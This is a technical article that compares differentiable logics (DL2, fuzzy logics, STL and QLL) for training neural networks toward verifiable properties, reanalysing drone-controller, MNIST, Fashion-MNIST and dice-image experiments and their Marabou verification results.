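| Far above the line: output at least 0.187 (pitch down) | 34.38%; 3.6 | 98.44%; 6.6 | 98.44%; 6.9 |
| Close to the line at a suitable pitch angle: output from 0.184 to 0.19 | 0%; 3.6 | 95.31%; 10.4 | Gödel, Łukasiewicz and product: 82.81%; 10.8. Yager: 85.94%; 11.2 |
| Just above the line, fast and pitching down: output at most 0.187 (pitch up) | 0%; 3.6 | 95.31%; 12.3 | 92.19%; 11.6 |
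| Lipschitz robustness, with a limit of 0.3 | 0%; 3.6 | 71.88%; 18.5 | 93.75%; 21.7 |

Every network trained with a logic satisfied its property on all the random samples, but this training raised the prediction error to about two to six times the baseline's, or up to 18% of the controller's output range.

None of the four properties contains "or", so the experiment does not test the disjunction that makes ACAS Xu interesting. Only the second property has a connective, the "and" between its two limits, and it is the only one for which the study lists the fuzzy logics separately. Even on this property the fuzzy logics give the same loss, because they can differ only when both comparisons fail, and an output cannot be both below 0.184 and above 0.19. This is why the results for Gödel, Łukasiewicz and product logic are almost identical. Yager logic's extra 3 points must come from something other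 than its truth values, such as rounding or randomness in training.

DL2's lead of 9 to 12 percentage points on the same property is not strong evidence either. Over the controller's narrow output range, the fuzzy loss is almost exactly 2.7 times DL2's loss, and GradNorm should cancel most of that constant factor. All the percentages are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that each network was tested on 64 points, so the lead amounts to six or eight test points in one run per logic.

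The Lipschitz result is easier to attribute to a difference in the formulas. This property limits the change in output to 0.3 times the change in input. DL2's loss is the amount by which the output change exceeds that limit, while the fuzzy loss depends only on the ratio of the actual change to the permitted one. A steep response to a small input change therefore gives a small DL2 loss but a large fuzzy loss. The ratio also determines whether the property holds, which may explain the fuzzy network's 22-point lead.

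The paper's overview table swaps DL2's formulas, giving multiplication for "and" and addition for "or", but the software evidently used the correct ones. One of the two violations in the second property is always zero, so multiplying them would always have given zero, and the DL2 network would have learned nothing from the property.

A more serious limitation is that the boxes may include points on the wrong side of the line. The region "at least 2 metres above the line" has a sloping edge, but a box needs constant bounds. Flinkow and colleagues therefore used the line's height at each data point's horizontal position for the whole box. For a data point at x = 20, "far above" means any height over −18. If x can vary over its full range, as the printed definitions imply, the box also contains the point x = 5, y = −17, which is 12 metres below the line. The drone would then learn to pitch down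 where it should pitch up, which could account for part of the lost accuracy.

The framework paper also repeated the standard-robustness test on MNIST, with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05. DL2 and fuzzy logic reached almost the same security, 92.38% and 92.18%, but the DL2 network classified 96.96% of the images correctly and the fuzzy one 86.27%. In the larger 2025 comparison, with ε = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, fuzzy logic had been ahead by 13 points on security, so the order of the two logics was not stable even for one property on one dataset.

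### The one controller comparison with proofs

Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) did use a verifier in a companion study, *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*. They ran Marabou through Vehicle on drone controllers trained with DL2 and with Gödel logic, and compared these with two networks trained without a differentiable logic, one only on the data and one against attacks for Lipschitz robustness. Marabou can handle regions with sloping edges, so they verified the properties in their original form.

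For each network, they looked for the smallest distance from the line, in metres, at which Marabou could prove the property. A smaller distance means the proof covers more positions.

| Property | Data only | Attack training | DL2 | Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the line: pitch down | 46 | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Far below the line: pitch up | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |

Gödel logic comes first, but some of the results are trivial. According to the input ranges in the framework paper, no position is more than 45.9 metres above the line or 41.2 metres below it. At 46 and 42 metres, the region is therefore empty and the property is trivially true. This means the second row contains no real proof for any network, and neither does the data-only entry in the first row.

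That leaves 30 metres for DL2 and 27 for Gödel logic, compared with the 2 metres used to train both networks. The proofs cover about 13% (DL2) and 19% (Gödel logic) of the positions at least 2 metres above the line. Kessler and colleagues conclude that a controller with such wide margins would be useless in practice. DL2 also did no better than attack training that did not involve this property.

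The first property is a single comparison, so Gödel logic represents all four fuzzy logics here, and its loss is again nearly proportional to DL2's. With one network per logic, a difference of 3 metres is not enough to rank them.

Two further properties did not separate the logics. Marabou failed to prove that the data-only and attack-trained networks keep their output intermediate near the line, and the study lists no result for DL2 or Gödel logic. All four networks satisfied, at every distance, the requirement to pitch up when just above the line, fast and pitching down. This is puzzling because the baseline in the framework paper satisfied that paper's version of the property on none of the random samples. The results may differ because the two studies used different regions and networks. Kessler and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully investigate training with logics, partly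 because the networks differed in structure and partly because of unresolved problems with Marabou.

### ACAS Xu itself

No study appears to have trained ACAS Xu networks under two or more of these logics and then verified them. Flinkow and colleagues (2026) cite ACAS Xu as a motivation, but their experiments use only images.

The missing training data are an obstacle, though researchers have worked around it for other purposes. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) describes two networks trained for the ACAS Xu property φ9 with modified source code from HorizontalCAS, a related system. HorizontalCAS fixes the two aircraft's speeds at 200 and 185, so its networks have three inputs instead of five. It cannot cover properties that require much higher speeds, such as φ2.

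Verification time is a smaller problem. In the 2026 competition, each of the 186 ACAS Xu checks had a limit of 116 seconds, so the full set could take up to six hours. With five logics and five random starts each, verifying all 25 networks would take just over six days if every check ran to the limit, which is less than verification took in the 2026 image study.

Such proofs would still cover only the network's response to a single set of readings. In flight, each advisory changes the readings that follow. *Differentiable Logic for Correct-by-Construction Neural Networks* (Flinkow, 2026) cites earlier work in which ACAS Xu networks verified in isolation turned out to be unsafe in this closed loop. Kessler and colleagues used a tool called CORA to analyse the drone's closed loop. From a range of starting heights, the attack-trained controller brought the drone within 2 metres of the line after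 20 seconds, but the data-only controller did not. They report no such test for the controllers trained with DL2 or Gödel logic.

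## 2026: all the logics under one verifier

By early 2026, no comparison had run a verifier on networks trained with all four fuzzy logics, and the comparisons that reported proofs had tested only one network per logic. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) still called it unclear which differentiable logic suits this kind of training. In May 2026, Flinkow and colleagues trained networks with DL2, the four fuzzy logics, STL and their new logic, QLL, and ran the verifier Marabou on all of them. QLL ranked first or tied for first on every property. The fuzzy logics' results were so close to the baseline that the study gives almost no basis for ranking them against each other.

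### The same training for every logic

The networks have about the same small layout as those Marabou checked in 2025. Flinkow and colleagues trained each network for 100 epochs, repeated every run from five random starts, and reported averages with standard deviations. Marabou again had 30 seconds per image and checked a fixed random subset of the test images. Judging by the percentages, this subset apparently had 100 images for the two larger datasets.

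The weight λ scales each logic's gradient to half the size of the prediction gradient. For example, if the prediction gradient has size 2.0 and the logical gradient has size 0.01, λ is 100 and the weighted logical gradient has size 1.0. If only a handful of images in a batch of 512 have a positive logical loss, the whole weighted logical gradient comes from those images.

Identical, untuned settings affect some logics more than others. The attack used 2 random restarts per image (3 for the dice photographs), whereas the 2025 comparison used 3 to 70. The losses of DL2 and the fuzzy logics are flat wherever the property holds, so having few restarts hurts them more than it hurts STL and QLL, whose losses still slope there.

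STL and QLL also have a parameter that sets how closely their "and" and "or" follow the maximum and minimum. The study tested four values of it (1, 2, 5 and 10) on two of the properties and used 5 on the rest. Yager logic had p = 2 throughout, and DL2 has no parameter to adjust. Reporting the best result from the four values gives STL and QLL a small advantage on those two properties.

Only three of the study's seven experiments include the fuzzy logics: classification robustness on MNIST and the two dice properties. The fuzzy logics are missing from classification robustness on Fashion-MNIST, the clothing and footwear property, and both experiments on strong classification robustness. Other researchers could run the missing tests, since the training code is public and PyPI's *Property-Driven Machine Learning* lists all four fuzzy logics alongside DL2 and STL.

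### Four properties with connectives

Classification robustness, with its nine comparisons joined by "and", had a radius ε of 0.2 on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

The clothing/footwear property, on Fashion-MNIST with ε = 0.1, uses two groups of classes. Clothing includes T-shirts, pullovers, dresses, coats and shirts, and footwear includes sandals, sneakers and ankle boots. For a picture of clothing, the logit of the true class must be at least as large as all three footwear logits. For a picture of footwear, it must be at least as large as all five clothing logits. A network that mistakes a shirt for a coat can still satisfy this property, so the share of images with a proof can exceed the network's prediction accuracy.

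The last two properties use photographs of dice. The dataset has only 340 images, each showing three faces of a die, and 68 of them form the test set. The network outputs six logits, one per face, and under the usual rule it predicts a face when that logit is above zero. Opposite faces can never be visible together, and a view that shows three faces always includes one from each opposite pair. This gives two properties, both with ε = 4/255:

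- Not both: for each opposite pair i and j, "not i, or not j".
- Exactly one: for each opposite pair, "(not i, or not j) and (i or j)".

"Not both" is weaker than "exactly one". A network that predicted no faces at all would always satisfy "not both" but never "exactly one". The networks did not do this, since their prediction accuracy stayed between 82% and 86%.

A network cannot satisfy these properties vacuously, because none of them has a premise that the network could make false. The true label determines which comparisons apply, and that label comes from the data.

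### What Marabou proved

The table gives the percentage of images with a proof and its standard deviation over the repeated runs. The number in brackets also counts the unknowns as proved, so it is the highest score the networks could have reached with unlimited verification time. For clothing/footwear and "not both", the STL and QLL rows show the best of the four settings.

| Logic | Classification robustness, MNIST | Clothing/footwear | Exactly one | Not both |
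|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 (0) | 19.0 ± 0.0 (20.8) | 6.2 ± 6.2 (11.8) | 12.4 ± 12.1 (18.0) |
| DL2 | 10.4 ± 21.6 (36.8) | 31.0 ± 19.0 (67.6) | 3.2 ± 3.0 (9.7) | 13.5 ± 16.2 (17.9) |
| Gödel | 0 (0.4) | – | 2.9 ± 4.2 (13.2) | 12.4 ± 12.1 (18.0) |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 (0.2) | – | 5.9 ± 6.2 (14.0) | 12.4 ± 12.1 (18.0) |
| Product | 0 (0.5) | – | 3.4 ± 3.4 (13.7) | 12.9 ± 13.2 (17.3) |
| Yager, p = 2 | 0 (0.2) | – | 3.4 ± 3.1 (9.8) | 11.8 ± 11.3 (18.0) |
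| STL | 0 (4.0) | 28.4 ± 16.0 (62.8) | 10.6 ± 9.1 (15.0) | 82.4 ± 18.9 (82.7) |
| QLL | 46.0 ± 23.2 (76.0) | 97.4 ± 2.5 (99.4) | 14.7 ± 10.3 (20.6) | 82.9 ± 7.2 (84.1) |

On MNIST classification, Marabou proved robustness for 46.0% of images with QLL, but for none with STL or any fuzzy logic. QLL's prediction accuracy was 96.1%, 1.5 points below the baseline's 97.6%. On Fashion-MNIST, where the comparison did not include the fuzzy logics, Marabou proved the same property for 23.2 ± 9.6% of images with QLL and for none with the baseline, DL2 or STL.

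DL2's mean of 10.4% on MNIST comes almost entirely from one of its five networks. Five scores can have a mean of 10.4% and a standard deviation of 21.6 only if one of them is about 49% and the other four add up to about 3%. So one DL2 network did as well as an average QLL network, and the other four did almost as badly as the networks trained with fuzzy logics.

The four fuzzy logics' identical scores fit the prediction from their formulas that they would behave alike on classification robustness. But this is weak confirmation, because all four scored zero, which would hide any differences between them.

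### Nineteen free proofs

The baseline's score on clothing/footwear is the same in every run, although its score at half the radius varies by 11 points. This is probably because Fashion-MNIST also contains trousers and bags, which belong to neither group. The property places no constraint on these images, so every network satisfies it on them. They make up a fifth of the dataset, and a random subset of 100 images could easily contain 19.

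If so, the baseline has no proofs on the 81 images where the property imposes a constraint. On those images, DL2's average falls from 31.0% to about 15%, and the best STL setting falls from 28.4% to about 12%. QLL hardly changes, with its best setting still at about 97% and its worst falling from 87.2% to 84%. The ranking stays the same, but QLL's advantage over DL2 grows from a factor of three to a factor of six.

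QLL did best here with its softest setting, p = 1, and its other three settings scored between 87.2% and 90.4%. All four STL settings scored between 25.8% and 28.4%, so the choice of setting does not explain the gap between the two logics. QLL's prediction accuracy was 84.4% to 85.3%, compared with 87.4% for the baseline.

### The dice properties

"Exactly one" was hard for every logic. Over five runs, Marabou proved 50 of 340 checks for QLL, or about one in seven, compared with 36 for STL, 21 for the baseline and 11 for DL2. All four fuzzy logics also had fewer proofs than the baseline. Training with DL2 or a fuzzy logic therefore brought no visible benefit, but there are too few proofs to show that it does harm.

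The fuzzy results are also less certain than their standard deviations suggest. Product and Yager logic each scored 3.4%, which can't be an average over five networks tested on 68 images each, because 11 proofs out of 340 would give 3.2% and 12 would give 3.5%. The printed scores instead fit averages over two or three networks per fuzzy logic, so Łukasiewicz logic's lead over the other three fuzzy logics could come from a few images on one network.

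On "not both", STL and QLL scored between 69.7% and 82.9% in all their settings, while everything else scored between 11.8% and 13.5%. The best STL and QLL settings differ by 0.5 points, which is two checks out of 340. Flinkow and colleagues write that QLL consistently performs better than any other logic, but in their full results STL and QLL are nearly tied here and score identically on strong classification robustness.

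The rows for Gödel and Łukasiewicz logic match the baseline to the last printed digit in share of proofs, prediction accuracy, unknowns, proofs at half the radius and all standard deviations. The simplest explanation is that the logical loss never changed these networks, so training from the same random starts on the same data reproduced the baseline.

The fuzzy comparison rule from the 2025 study would have this effect. Under that rule, "this logit is at most 0" has a truth value of

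1 − max(logit, 0) / |logit|

which is 1 for every negative logit and 0 for every positive one. A logit of 0.01 and a logit of 10 count as equally false, so neither the attack nor the training update has a slope to follow. If the 2026 study kept this rule, a threshold of zero would have switched off the fuzzy logics on the dice properties before their "and" or "or" came into play. The explanation is incomplete, because product and Yager logic should then match the baseline exactly too, and their scores differ from it slightly.

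### Half the radius

Flinkow and colleagues also ran Marabou at half the training radius. A smaller radius makes every property easier to satisfy and verify, so a logic that nearly succeeded at the full radius should improve sharply.

| Logic | Classification robustness, MNIST (ε = 0.1) | Clothing/footwear (ε = 0.05) | Exactly one (ε = 2/255) | Not both (ε = 2/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0% | 54.0% | 27.6% | 40.9% |
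| DL2 | 38.6% | 85.6% | 25.3% | 44.4% |
| Fuzzy logics | 0% | – | 28.9–31.9% | 40.9–45.3% |
| STL | 1.4% | 79.2–85.0% | 34.7% | 88.8–92.4% |
| QLL | 88.2% | 99.4–99.8% | 42.4% | 88.8–93.8% |

DL2 improved most on clothing/footwear, where its gap to QLL shrank from at least 56 points at the full radius to about 14. Training with DL2 had clearly helped the networks satisfy the property, but not across the whole ball. On MNIST, its five networks still ranged from very good to very poor, with a standard deviation of 40.9 points.

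The fuzzy logics stayed at zero on MNIST even here. Counting every unknown result as a success would raise Gödel logic to 15.8%, but the baseline would also reach 13.8%. On both dice properties, the fuzzy logics stayed within five percentage points of the baseline. Marabou's 30-second limit therefore doesn't explain their low results at the full radius.

### Which leads survive the timeouts

A longer time limit could not reverse a logic's lead if that logic already has more proofs than its rival has proofs and unknowns combined. QLL's lead over every other logic meets this condition on MNIST classification robustness, where QLL has 46.0% proven and DL2 could reach at most 36.8%. Its lead also meets the condition on clothing/footwear, where QLL's weakest setting has 87.2% and DL2 could reach at most 67.6%. On Fashion-MNIST classification robustness, QLL has 23.2% and DL2 could reach at most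 12.0%.

On "exactly one", QLL's 14.7% is higher than the baseline, DL2 or any of the fuzzy logics could reach, but Łukasiewicz logic could get to 14.0%, less than one image behind. STL could overtake QLL with 15.0%. On "not both", STL and QLL both score far higher than the others could, and neither has a safe lead over the other.

DL2's lead over the fuzzy logics and STL on MNIST also holds, since 10.4% is more than any of them could reach, but it depends on the one successful network. DL2's results overlap with STL's on clothing/footwear and with those of the fuzzy logics on both dice properties. No fuzzy logic has a safe lead over another in any comparison.

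An attack can lower some of these ceilings further, because an input with a known violation cannot satisfy the property. The study's strongest attack, described below, found violations for all but 23.1% of the test images on DL2's MNIST networks. The verifier was run on a random subset of these images, so DL2's ceiling is probably nearer 23% than 36.8%. By the same reasoning, QLL's ceiling on that property falls from 76.0% to about 68%, and DL2's on clothing/footwear from 67.6% to about 62%.

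These tests compare averages and leave out the variation between random starts, which is large for almost every score in the study.

### Attacks that found almost nothing

Each trained network was attacked twice, once with the loss of its own logic and once with the QLL loss. The QLL attack gives a fairer comparison because it uses the same loss for every network. The table shows the results of both attacks for MNIST classification robustness, along with constraint accuracy on random samples and the share Marabou proved.

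| Logic | Random samples | Attack with own loss | Attack with QLL loss | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 94.0% | – | 0.0% | 0% |
| DL2 | 84.5% | 70.4% | 23.1% | 10.4% |
| Gödel | 95.3% | 94.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Łukasiewicz | 94.6% | 92.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Product | 95.3% | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Yager, p = 2 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| STL | 85.0% | 68.5% | 8.2% | 0% |
| QLL | 95.9% | 67.7% | 67.8% | 46.0% |

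Judged by their own losses, the Gödel networks appear the most secure, at 94.7%, and the QLL networks the least. Attacking with the QLL loss almost reverses this order, and Marabou's results support the new order. On the Gödel networks, Marabou refuted the property for 99.6% of the images and left the other 0.4% undecided, so nearly all of their apparent security was false.

The paper's main table is easy to misread because it gives the own-loss score for every trained network but the QLL-loss score for the baseline, which has no logic of its own. As a result, Gödel training appears to raise security from 0% to 94.7%, when the rise under the same attack is from 0% to 0.3%.

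The own-loss attacks on the fuzzy networks were little better than random sampling at finding violations. For Gödel logic, 95.3% of random samples satisfied the property, and the attack found no violation for 94.7% of images. The networks misclassify 2.5% of the unperturbed test images, and these already violate the property. The attack found new violations for only about 3% of images, although almost every image had a violation in its ball.

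The flat loss explains this, because the attack had only two random starts per image and rarely began at a violation. Where the property holds, the QLL loss still varies with how close a wrong class's score is to the true class's, so the attack can follow its gradient across the boundary.

Training used the same search, so the few images that still produced a logical loss were probably mostly ones the network already got wrong. The prediction loss penalizes those errors anyway, which would explain why the fuzzy networks ended up so close to the baseline.

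DL2's loss is flat in the same places, yet its own attack found violations for 29.6% of the images and one of its networks did well. STL's loss has no such flat region, but its own attack still missed most of the violations that the QLL attack found. Flatness alone therefore cannot fully explain the ranking of the logics.

### Two kinds of gap between attack and proof

According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), training on attack examples usually makes networks resistant to the same types of attack but leaves them unsuited to formal guarantees. Such a network may be robust but too complicated for the verifier to reach an answer. For the MNIST networks trained with fuzzy logics, by contrast, Marabou settled almost every case and found the property false.

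For DL2 on clothing/footwear, DL2's own attack found a violation for only 0.2% of the test images, while the QLL attack found one for 38.2%. Marabou refuted the property for 32.4% of images, proved it for 31.0% and left 36.6% undecided, so much of the apparent security was false. For the QLL networks with p = 1, the attack and proof results nearly matched, as 99.4% of images survived either attack and 97.4% had a proof.

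Scores under the QLL attack may favour networks trained with QLL, because those networks trained against the same attack and could have learned to resist it while remaining open to others. But QLL has the same advantage on MNIST and clothing/footwear when the networks are verified with Marabou, which does not use any logic's loss.

Flinkow and colleagues conclude that QLL consistently has the smallest gap between the share of images that survive attack and the share with proofs. Its gap is smaller than those of DL2 and the fuzzy logics, but not always smaller than STL's. On "exactly one", 51.5% of images survived QLL's own attack and 14.7% had proofs, a gap of 36.8 points, compared with 31.2 points for STL.

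Capucci and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2026 study, summarise its outcome more broadly, saying that a low logical loss does not lead to good verification performance with any of the most popular differentiable logics. This holds for the fuzzy logics in all three experiments that included them and for DL2 in most of its seven. It does not hold for STL on "not both", where STL verified as many images as QLL.

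Even the QLL attack was a poor substitute for a verifier on the dice. On the QLL networks, it found no violation of "exactly one" for 49.7% of the images, but Marabou's results show that the property holds for at most 20.6%, so the attack missed violations for at least 29%. On "not both", it missed violations for at least 14% of the images with the best QLL setting and 15% with the best STL setting.

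## Why the logics with unbounded truth values verified more often

DL2 and the fuzzy logics give every comparison that holds the same perfect score, whether it holds by a little or a lot. STL and QLL give a better score to a comparison that holds comfortably than to one that barely holds. The leading explanation for the 2026 results is based on this difference, which one experiment in that study isolates. It accounts well for why DL2 and the fuzzy logics verified less often, but not for QLL's lead over STL.

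### Two logics over the whole real line

Both logics score "x ≤ y" as x − y. The loss is negative when the comparison holds and positive when it fails, and "not A" reverses the sign. Varnai and Dimarogonas used positive values for true because they were designing a reward, and Flinkow and colleagues flipped the sign to get a loss.

For statements with losses a and b, QLL uses these formulas, where log is the natural logarithm:

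- A and B: (1/p) × log(e^(pa) + e^(pb))
- A or B: −(1/p) × log(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb))

The parameter p is called hardness. As it grows, "and" approaches the larger of the two losses and "or" approaches the smaller. The gradient of "A and B" with respect to a is e^(pa) / (e^(pa) + e^(pb)). The gradients with respect to a and b are always positive and add up to 1, and the worse violation has the larger gradient.

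QLL gains this smoothness by giving up idempotence. The loss of "A and A" is higher than the loss of A by log(2)/p, or 0.14 at p = 5. Two comparisons that each hold by 0.1 therefore have a joint loss of +0.04, although both are true. This error never makes a false "and" count as true, because the result is never below the larger loss, but it can do so for a false "or", since two alternatives that each fail by 0.1 score −0.04. Łukasiewicz logic has a similar fault, and its gradient also vanishes, whereas QLL's does not.

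The STL conjunction takes more steps. Let m be the largest loss among the parts, and for each part with loss ℓ let r = (ℓ − m)/m, its distance from the worst part relative to m. Then the loss of the conjunction is:

- if m is positive: m × (sum of e^((1+ν)r)) / (sum of e^(νr))
- if m is negative: (sum of ℓ × e^(−νr)) / (sum of e^(−νr))
- if m is zero: 0

The parameter ν has the same effect as p, and *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* proves that the conjunction approaches the value of its worst part as ν grows. The conjunction always has the right sign, and "A and A" has the same loss as A. But Varnai and Dimarogonas showed that their full list of requirements forces the conjunction to be non-monotone. If one part fails by 1 and the other steadily improves, the joint loss must fall below 1 and then rise back toward it.

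This has an awkward effect on gradients. Suppose the toy classifier scores a picture of a shirt 3.8 for shirt, 4.0 for coat and 3.9 for boot, so "coat ≤ shirt" fails by 0.2 and "boot ≤ shirt" by 0.1. The table gives the joint loss and the gradient for each part, with p and ν set to 5, as they were for classification robustness. The last two columns repeat the calculation for comparisons that hold by 0.1 and 0.2.

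| Logic | Fail by 0.2 and 0.1 | Gradients | Hold by 0.1 and 0.2 | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 0.3 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| STL | 0.194 | 1.02 and −0.09 | −0.101 | 1.06 and −0.03 |
| QLL | 0.295 | 0.62 and 0.38 | −0.005 | 0.62 and 0.38 |

STL's negative gradients point the wrong way, so in the first case its loss falls slightly if boot's violation gets worse. With two violated parts and ν = 5, this happens whenever the smaller violation is less than about 77% of the larger one.

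### What a flat loss does to the search

The difference between the logics is easiest to see in strong classification robustness. If the true-class logit is 0.1 above its threshold, DL2's loss and gradient are both 0, while in STL and QLL the loss is −0.1 and its gradient still has size 1.

A zero gradient affects both steps of training. The attack has no direction to follow, and once it returns a point where the property holds, the logical loss stops changing the network's weights, even if the property fails elsewhere in the ball.

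The toy network illustrates the first effect. Its shirt logit is 4.0 + 3a + b, and changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel can lower it to 3.6. With a threshold of 3.7, the property fails on one twenty-fourth of the square. At least one of two random starting points would land there about one time in twelve. Otherwise, a search with DL2's loss would stay where it began. The signed loss is −0.3 − 3a − b, so a search with it lowers both pixels and reaches a violation from x̂ in two steps of 0.04. On an image with 784 pixels, random starts are far less likely to help.

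Even a very small gradient is enough for this kind of attack, which uses only the gradient's sign. Flinkow and colleagues want gradients that shrink as a property becomes satisfied but never reach zero, and call them "adversarially informative".

### An experiment with no connectives

The 2026 study trained networks for strong classification robustness on MNIST, with ε = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.7, and on Fashion-MNIST, with ε = 0.2 and a threshold of 0.6. The property is a single comparison, so STL and QLL have the same loss, and their reported results are identical. DL2's loss differs only in that it replaces negative values with zero. This experiment did not include the fuzzy logics.

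| Measure | Baseline | DL2 | STL and QLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, proved | 2.0 ± 1.9% | 24.2 ± 10.3% | 93.4 ± 9.4% |
| MNIST, unknown | 14.2% | 29.2% | 6.6% |
| MNIST, refuted | 83.8% | 46.6% | 0% |
| MNIST, proved at half the radius | 66.6% | 95.6% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, proved | 0% | 15.2 ± 9.3% | 99.0 ± 1.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, unknown | 0.6% | 17.8% | 1.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, refuted | 99.4% | 67.0% | 0% |
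| Fashion-MNIST, proved at half the radius | 41.0% | 85.0% | 100% |

Marabou found no violations on the STL and QLL networks. Counting every unknown as a proof would raise DL2 to only 53.4% on MNIST and 33.0% on Fashion-MNIST, so a longer time limit could not close the gap. The extra proofs did not reduce accuracy much, since the networks trained with DL2, STL and QLL all came within 0.7 points of the baseline.

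Attacks on the finished DL2 networks support the first half of the explanation. With DL2's own loss, which also guided the search for violations during training, the attack found no violation for any test image in either dataset. With the QLL loss, which here differs only in having no flat region, it found violations for 37.3% of the MNIST images and 60.6% of the Fashion-MNIST images.

There is less direct evidence for the second half, that training should keep optimizing for the property after it holds. The signed loss changed both the search and the weight updates. A run that used the signed loss for the search and DL2's loss for the updates would separate their effects, but the study did not include one.

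DL2's much better scores at half the radius suggest that a stricter training target might make up for its flat loss. The 2025 DL2 network, trained with a larger radius and a higher threshold, was verified on 99% of the images at ε = 0.1. This is only weak evidence, because the threshold, the weighting method and the number of attack restarts differed from those used in 2026.

STL and QLL also benefit from the property's loophole, because the signed loss keeps falling as a network raises all its logits together, and the weighting rule stops this effect from weakening. Training on MNIST involved nearly 12,000 updates with a learning rate of 0.001, so the output layer's biases alone could have risen by more than 10, while the thresholds were below 1. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a flat loss leaves violations uncorrected, but weak evidence that removing the flat region makes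 labels more stable.

### QLL and ordinary adversarial training

Classification robustness has no such loophole, and there QLL's loss turns out to be a familiar one. The study's formula requires the true-class logit to be at least as large as every logit, including itself. Write y_c for the true-class logit and y_i for the logit of class i. With p = 1, the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy:

1. Each comparison "y_i ≤ y_c" has the loss y_i − y_c. For the true class itself this is 0.
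2. Joining them with "and" gives log(sum of e^(y_i − y_c)), where the sum runs over all classes.
3. Taking y_c out of the sum gives log(sum of e^(y_i)) − y_c.
4. This equals −log(e^(y_c) / sum of e^(y_i)), which is minus the logarithm of the probability that softmax assigns to the true class.

The toy classifier confirms this. At x̂, where the logits are 4.0, 3.5 and −1.0, the QLL loss is log(1 + e^(−0.5) + e^(−5)), or 0.48, the same as the prediction loss. At the bad corner, where the shirt probability is 45%, both losses are 0.80.

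The total training loss at p = 1 is therefore the cross-entropy on the original picture plus λ times the cross-entropy on the worst perturbed picture the attack can find. This is the version of adversarial training that mixes clean and perturbed examples. Adversarial training is the usual way to make image classifiers resist small changes.

The study used p = 5 for its classification robustness runs, which makes the loss one fifth of the cross-entropy computed on logits multiplied by 5. The weighting rule cancels the factor of one fifth, so the training differs from ordinary adversarial training only in its sharper softmax, which concentrates the gradient on the strongest wrong class.

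The study's only baseline is networks trained on the data alone, so it has no comparison with adversarial training. A QLL run with p = 1 would have supplied one, but Flinkow and colleagues tried that setting only on clothing/footwear and "not both".

Without that comparison, it is unclear whether QLL's 46.0% on MNIST is due at all to the logic. If ordinary adversarial training did equally well, QLL would be reproducing a known method for this property, while DL2, STL and the fuzzy logics do worse than that method. If adversarial training did much worse, the sharper softmax would explain QLL's result. Neither outcome would make QLL less useful for the many other properties it can express.

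Adversarial training could also compete with the logics on the other properties with connectives. A network that ranks the true class highest throughout the ball automatically satisfies the clothing/footwear property. On the dice, a network that predicts all six faces correctly throughout the ball satisfies both constraints. This is plausible because DL2 did no better than adversarial training in the drone study.

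### Range or slope?

Flinkow and colleagues suggest two reasons for the results on strong classification robustness: STL and QLL avoid zero gradients, and their range of values matches cross-entropy better. The experiment cannot separate these reasons, because replacing negative values with zero both shortens the range and flattens the loss.

The study writes classification robustness with cross-entropy, which is always positive, so QLL never uses the negative half of its range on this property. Its loss there has the same lower limit as DL2's, zero, but approaches that limit without reaching it and so keeps a slope. QLL still had far more proofs than DL2. This suggests that the slope matters more than the negative values, although the two logics also differ in how they combine comparisons.

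A cleaner test would replace DL2's max(x − y, 0) with softplus, log(1 + e^(x − y)), which Flinkow and colleagues mention as a possible way to interpret comparisons in QLL. Softplus is always positive, and its gradient is never zero. If DL2 with softplus matched QLL on strong classification robustness, the negative half of the range would be unnecessary.

### Why STL fell behind QLL

STL's loss is not flat where a property holds, yet Marabou did not prove classification robustness for any image on the MNIST networks trained with STL. Flinkow and colleagues attribute STL's weaker results to its gradients. They compared both logics' gradients with those of the plain maximum, which depend only on the worst violation, and found that STL's deviate strongly. The negative gradients in the worked example are part of this deviation, and a larger ν does not remove them. In a conjunction of two parts,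 the negative gradient can still reach about a tenth of the full gradient, though this happens where the two losses are closer together.

The study also used slightly different formulas for the two logics. It left the true class's comparison with itself out of the STL version, because that comparison always has a loss of 0 and STL returns 0 whenever the worst loss is 0. The QLL version keeps the comparison, which makes the gradient for the strongest rival shrink as the true class pulls ahead. Otherwise, the gradients of the remaining comparisons would always add up to 1, even for a picture that is already very secure. At p = 5, with one serious rival, the rival's gradient is 0.73 when the true class trails by 0.2, 0.08 when it leads by 0.5, and less than 0.01 when it leads by 1.

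STL's gradient stays close to 1 in all three cases. An image that easily satisfies the constraint therefore counts as much as one that violates it, and training can lower the average loss by widening margins that are already safe. This could explain much of the gap on classification robustness.

The extra zero cannot explain the gap on clothing/footwear. That property compares the true class only with classes from the other group, so neither logic has the extra zero there, yet QLL still had at least three times as many proofs as STL. STL's attack found violations for only 0.2% of the test images, while the QLL attack found them for 42% to 44% on the same networks. A flat loss could explain why DL2's attack failed in the same way, but STL's loss is not flat. Wrong-way gradients of at most a tenth seem too small to mislead an attack that badly, so this result remains unexplained.

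### The case for shadow-lifting

The rival explanation is that DL2, STL and QLL do better because every part of their conjunctions receives a gradient, a property called shadow-lifting. In 2025, Flinkow and colleagues concluded from their attack experiments that shadow-lifting was not very important. But in 2026, Flinkow and colleagues wrote that their results confirm its value, because the fuzzy logics did consistently worse than the logics that have it.

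Product logic and STL both have a shadow-lifting "and", but neither had any proofs on MNIST classification robustness, so shadow-lifting alone doesn't explain why some logics verified more often. The largest difference between DL2 and the two logics with signed losses appeared on strong classification robustness, which has no "and".

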